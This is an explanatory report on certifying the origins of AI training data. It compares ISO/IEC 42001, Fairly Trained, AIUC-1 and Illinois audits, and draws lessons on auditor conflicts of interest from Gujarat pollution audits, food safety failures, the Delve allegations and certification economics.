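| Scheme | What an outsider checks | Does it cover origins? | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
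| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI work | Only whether it has a process for recording them | No complete count |
| Fairly Trained label | Rights to all training data, including that of models bought from others | Yes | 13 companies in December 2025 |
| AIUC-1 | Safety and security of an AI agent | No | No complete count |
| Dataset provenance standards | Nothing, unless a company hires an auditor separately | They set out what to record | No complete count |
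| Illinois audits | Whether a developer follows the state's rules on catastrophic risk | No | None until 2028 |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and records a company uses to control its AI work. One of its controls is a process for recording where data came from. A company can leave out a control if it explains why in its Statement of Applicability, so a buyer who cares about origins should ask for that document as well as the certificate.

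Certificates under the standard can be narrow. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, got one in November 2024 for four named services and passed its first follow-up audit a year later. One of the four, Bedrock, sells access to models from several developers, but the certificate covers how Amazon runs Bedrock, not what data trained each model. A certificate that the software company Auditdata (2026) received in April covers its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work, and includes a warning that it "does not authorize the labeling of products".

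There is no reliable count of these certificates. *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025), by the consultancy Global STD, shows that the 2024 ISO Survey, the usual source for such numbers, covered 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. The certifiers are supervised, however. ISO (2025) published a separate standard for bodies that audit AI management systems, and national accreditation bodies decide which firms meet such requirements.

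Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* is the closest thing to a certificate of origin. For each piece of training data, a developer must own it, have a contract to train on it, or take it from an openly licensed or public-domain source. Models that rely on fair use, the US copyright exception that many developers invoke for scraped text, don't qualify. The same conditions apply to any outside model the developer uses and any model that generated its synthetic data. The certification therefore covers a model's lineage through fine-tuning and distillation, which few of the laws and buyers' demands do.

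Under that rule, one uncertifiable base model disqualifies everything built on it. Disclosing all the training data isn't enough to make a base model certifiable. Ai2 published the data behind OLMo 3, so an auditor could inspect all of it, but much of it came from web crawls, and Ai2 has no license from each site's owner.

The certifier relies on the applicant's written submission and answers to follow-up questions. A company with revenue between $500,000 and $5 million pays $250 to apply and $2,000 a year. At $200 an hour, that covers about 11 hours of review, enough to read a description of the data and some contracts but not to inspect a large dataset. Certified companies are also expected to report changes in their practices. Adobe had licenses for the AI-generated pictures in Firefly's training set, but the label's rule on synthetic data would have excluded those pictures unless the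 image generators that made them also qualified. A reviewer would have learned about the pictures only if Adobe had known about them and disclosed them.

Demand for the label seems weak. Fairly Trained launched it with nine companies and later added five, but its list had 13 in December 2025, so at least one had left. Twelve of the 13 worked with music, sound or voice, and the other, KL3M, offered general models for businesses. In music, a few record companies and libraries can license a whole catalog, and rightsholders sue.

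AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that Fortune (2025) profiled at its launch, wrote the standard and also sells insurance for certified agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by security executive Lenny Zeltser, describes more than 50 controls covering risks such as hidden instructions that hijack an agent. AIUC tests each agent every quarter, and an outside auditor reviews the paperwork once a year. The certification firm LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. A buyer would learn from the certificate that the agent resisted attacks, but not which base model it runs on or what data trained that model.

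Dataset provenance standards are templates for records. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published one that lists facts such as a dataset's source and permitted uses. Following the template does not mean that anyone has vouched for the record. *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that sets security standards for cloud services, advises auditors to verify that the provider assesses data provenance. Auditors can do that without tracing any document to its owner.

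### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 2028, the requirement will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (Cooley, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer follows the state's rules on catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. These rules don't mention the origin of training data or the identity of a parent model, so a developer could pass the audit without disclosing either.

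The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Lawmakers could use the same arrangement for certifying data provenance.

The public version is less informative because the developer can first remove whatever it thinks it must to protect trade secrets or security, and has to explain the removals only as far as those concerns allow. No state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. DLA Piper also describes a bipartisan draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee independent verification organizations, which large developers would hire for audits. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

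### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether hired auditors tell the truth comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards look strong. An audit team could handle at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors.

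The system still worked badly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows that a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them.

The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

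1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

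Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just under it, where they looked less suspicious than a very clean result would have. False passes were 80 percent less common among plants in the new system. Those plants also cut their pollution. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator could believe the reports.

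Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. Their competence was the same under both, so the difference came from the arrangements. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped.

Certifiers of AI origins would face the same conflict of interest, but their errors would be harder to catch. A second agency can put another probe in a chimney. For a training dataset, a second auditor could at best recheck the records the developer had kept. If 2 percent of a dataset's licenses were false, contacting the owners of 150 licenses chosen at random would expose at least one with a probability of

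$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%.$$

Checking the licenses a developer lists does not show whether the developer also used unlisted data. An auditor would need evidence from the training run itself to find that out.

### Food plants that passed

In July 2011 an auditor inspected Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, and rated it "superior" with a score of 96 percent. About a week later people started falling ill with listeria from the farm's melons, and 33 died. The auditor had written in the report that the farm put no disinfectant in its wash water but still gave it the high rating, so a customer who saw only the score would have missed the most important fact in the report.

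The Peanut Corporation of America also had a "superior" rating, for a plant in Georgia, before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that sickened more than 700 people in 2008 and 2009 and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company had arranged and paid for the audit. Kellogg relied on it and had to recall its peanut butter crackers. Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to two of the company's plants years earlier and refused to buy from either. Those inspections gave Nestlé a better assessment than the audit gave Kellogg, although Nestlé had more to lose than the auditor did.

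These cases became famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often food auditors get it wrong. The Gujarat trial is better evidence on that point because the researchers rechecked ordinary plants chosen at random. The food cases do show that an auditor can record a danger accurately and still issue a good rating if the scoring rules give the danger little weight.

### Ready-made audit reports

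In March 2026 an anonymous customer of Delve, a startup that helps companies prepare for security audits, accused it of faking the audits. The post, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), alleged that the company drafted the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened. It also claimed that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients had used one of two audit firms over six months. Delve denies this. It says that it doesn't carry out audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor.

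Most of the reports were SOC 2 reports, which large companies already request from nearly every software supplier. If the allegations are right, hundreds of buyers accepted worthless evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certificates may bear the legal risk. Similarly, an AI vendor that told a hospital its data was certified would have to answer for that claim if the certificate turned out to be false.

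Delve reportedly handled certification for LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to more than 100 AI models. Days after the accusations, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's software that could steal passwords and cloud credentials. They were available for about 40 minutes, TechInformed reports. The attackers got in through a security scanner that LiteLLM used, which they had already compromised. An honest audit might not have prevented this, so the attack doesn't prove that the certificates were false, but it does show why a buyer can't treat a supplier's security certificate as a check on everything the supplier depends on. LiteLLM later said it would get new certificates and look for independent auditors.

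### How little a monopoly certifier needs to reveal

Even an honest certifier may tell buyers very little. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) that a certifier with no competitors can earn the most by revealing almost nothing. Suppose, for example, that sellers' products have quality $t$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each seller knows its product's quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. The certifier charges a fee $P$ and commits in advance to what it will disclose.

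If it discloses each product's exact quality, a certified seller earns $t - P$. Sellers below some cutoff $t^*$ don't bother, and buyers pay them the average for that group, $t^*/2$. The seller at the cutoff is indifferent, so

$$t^* - P = \frac{t^*}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad t^* = 2P.$$

At a fee of $P$, a share $1 - 2P$ of sellers buys the certificate, so the certifier's revenue per seller in the market is $P(1 - 2P)$. A fee of 1/4 maximizes this revenue at 1/8, with half the sellers buying the certificate.

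Now suppose the certifier gives a certificate to any seller who pays and discloses nothing else. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, every seller needs one. Buyers then pay the market average of 1/2 for any certified product, so the certifier can charge every seller nearly 1/2. It earns four times as much as with full disclosure, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate.

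The result depends on buyers treating a missing certificate as the worst possible sign, a belief that becomes self-fulfilling once nearly every seller has one. If some products are harmful, the certifier does best by refusing to certify them and revealing only that the rest met a minimum standard. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

A pass-or-fail label doesn't prove this behavior. Fairly Trained is a nonprofit, charges at most $6,500 in the first year, and rejects any AI model that relies on fair use. The economic model is more relevant to a future in which large buyers all demand the same commercial certificate. Suppliers would then pay to avoid looking suspicious, and the certifier would have little reason to publish more than the names of the companies that passed.

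### Approved organizations for drug wholesalers

The 2013 US drug tracing law included a plan for outside inspectors. FDA's *National Standards for the Licensure of Wholesale Drug Distributors* (2022) proposed uniform licensing rules for wholesalers and logistics companies, which had followed different rules in each state. Private "approved organizations" would review a company's qualifications and inspect its warehouses. The state or FDA would still decide whether to grant the license (Morgan Lewis, 2022), so a company couldn't buy one from an inspector, though an inspector could still mislead the regulator.

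National rules would also make it easier for regulators to act on each other's findings. Desjardins (2022), in *Public Interest Comment on The Food and Drug Administration’s Proposed Rule*, cites a wholesaler that lost its license in North Carolina for breaking drug distribution laws but kept active licenses in 23 other states. Similarly, an AI company could lose one certificate and still display others.

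The plan has moved slowly. FDA proposed the rule six years late, according to *FDA issues long-awaited licensing rules for drug distributors and 3PLs* (Eglovitch, 2022), and the standards would take effect two years after a final rule. *Pill Pushers' Paperwork* (PolicyRisk, 2026) reports that in February 2026 FDA was asking for comments on the information it would collect about approved organizations. In June FDA still described the licensing rule as a proposal. Even a final rule issued at the end of 2026 would not apply until the end of 2028, 15 years after Congress passed the law, so there is no record yet of how well such inspectors perform.

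### Fixing the conflict of interest

The table compares four remedies, and its last column gives the main obstacle to using each for AI origins. The Gujarat trial combined the first three.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Obstacle for AI origins |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A supplier picking the most lenient auditor | Few auditors have the skills, and some may work for rivals |
| Pooled payment | An auditor needing to please the supplier, or charging too little to do the work | Someone has to run the pool and collect the money |
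| Back-checks | False reports that nobody would otherwise catch | The second auditor needs access to the same secrets |
| Liability | A certifier profiting from a false certificate | Small certifiers can't pay large claims |

The Illinois law uses none of them. A developer chooses its own auditor and pays it directly. The law forbids the developer to tie payment to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the auditor will want to be hired again the next year, and auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite similar rules. An amendment could let the state assign auditors and order repeat checks, though the repeat checks would require giving a second auditor the same access as the first.

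Back-checks are probably the cheapest improvement because a few can deter many false reports. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and an agency has a 20 percent chance of rechecking each one, the auditor has about an 11 percent chance ($0.8^{10}$) of escaping detection. Back-checks deter an auditor only if it stands to lose more from one exposure than it gains from ten false reports. An auditor with a few small clients may prefer to close and reopen under another name.

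Liability gives certifiers a reason to be careful, but it may raise their fees beyond what developers will pay. A certifier that took on the copyright risk from the earlier indemnity example would expect to pay $50,000 a year in claims, more than seven times Fairly Trained's highest first-year fee. It would have to charge much more, inspect much more carefully, or refuse all but the safest clients. Its certificate would then be worth more to buyers, but many small developers would be unable to get one.

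AIUC offers a version of this remedy. The company writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they lose money if a certified agent causes harm. This argument holds only to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself. If it earns a fee on each policy and another insurer pays 90 percent of the claims, AIUC loses most of that incentive. The incentive also doesn't help verify origins, because an agent with an undeclared parent model can behave perfectly.

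Someone has to organize pooled payment, and buyers could do this without waiting for a law. American colleges already share one questionnaire for their software suppliers. They could also share an auditor, charge each supplier a flat fee, and assign the auditor themselves.

### Would certification concentrate too?

A few large firms will probably dominate certification. A certifier has to pay for accreditation, specialist staff and insurance before it signs up its first client. Suppliers want the certificate most buyers recognize, and buyers learn to recognize the one most suppliers have. The firms entering the market are already established. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) announces the firm's accreditation for the new standard, and AIUC's first auditor, Schellman, was already a large provider of compliance audits. Company audits also became concentrated, and four firms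 now dominate them.

Registries have the same effect. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, which already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The Alliance contributed to the AIUC-1 standard, so it has a stake in the mark's success. A new certifier with a stricter test would have to persuade the registry and thousands of buyers to accept it.

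More competition among certifiers wouldn't necessarily help. Gujarat had many rival audit firms, and they cut their prices until honest measurement was no longer profitable. In Lizzeri's model, competition improves disclosure because certifiers always follow the rules they announce. In a market for certificates of AI origin, buyers wouldn't gain much from having more certifiers unless somebody made the certifiers follow their rules.
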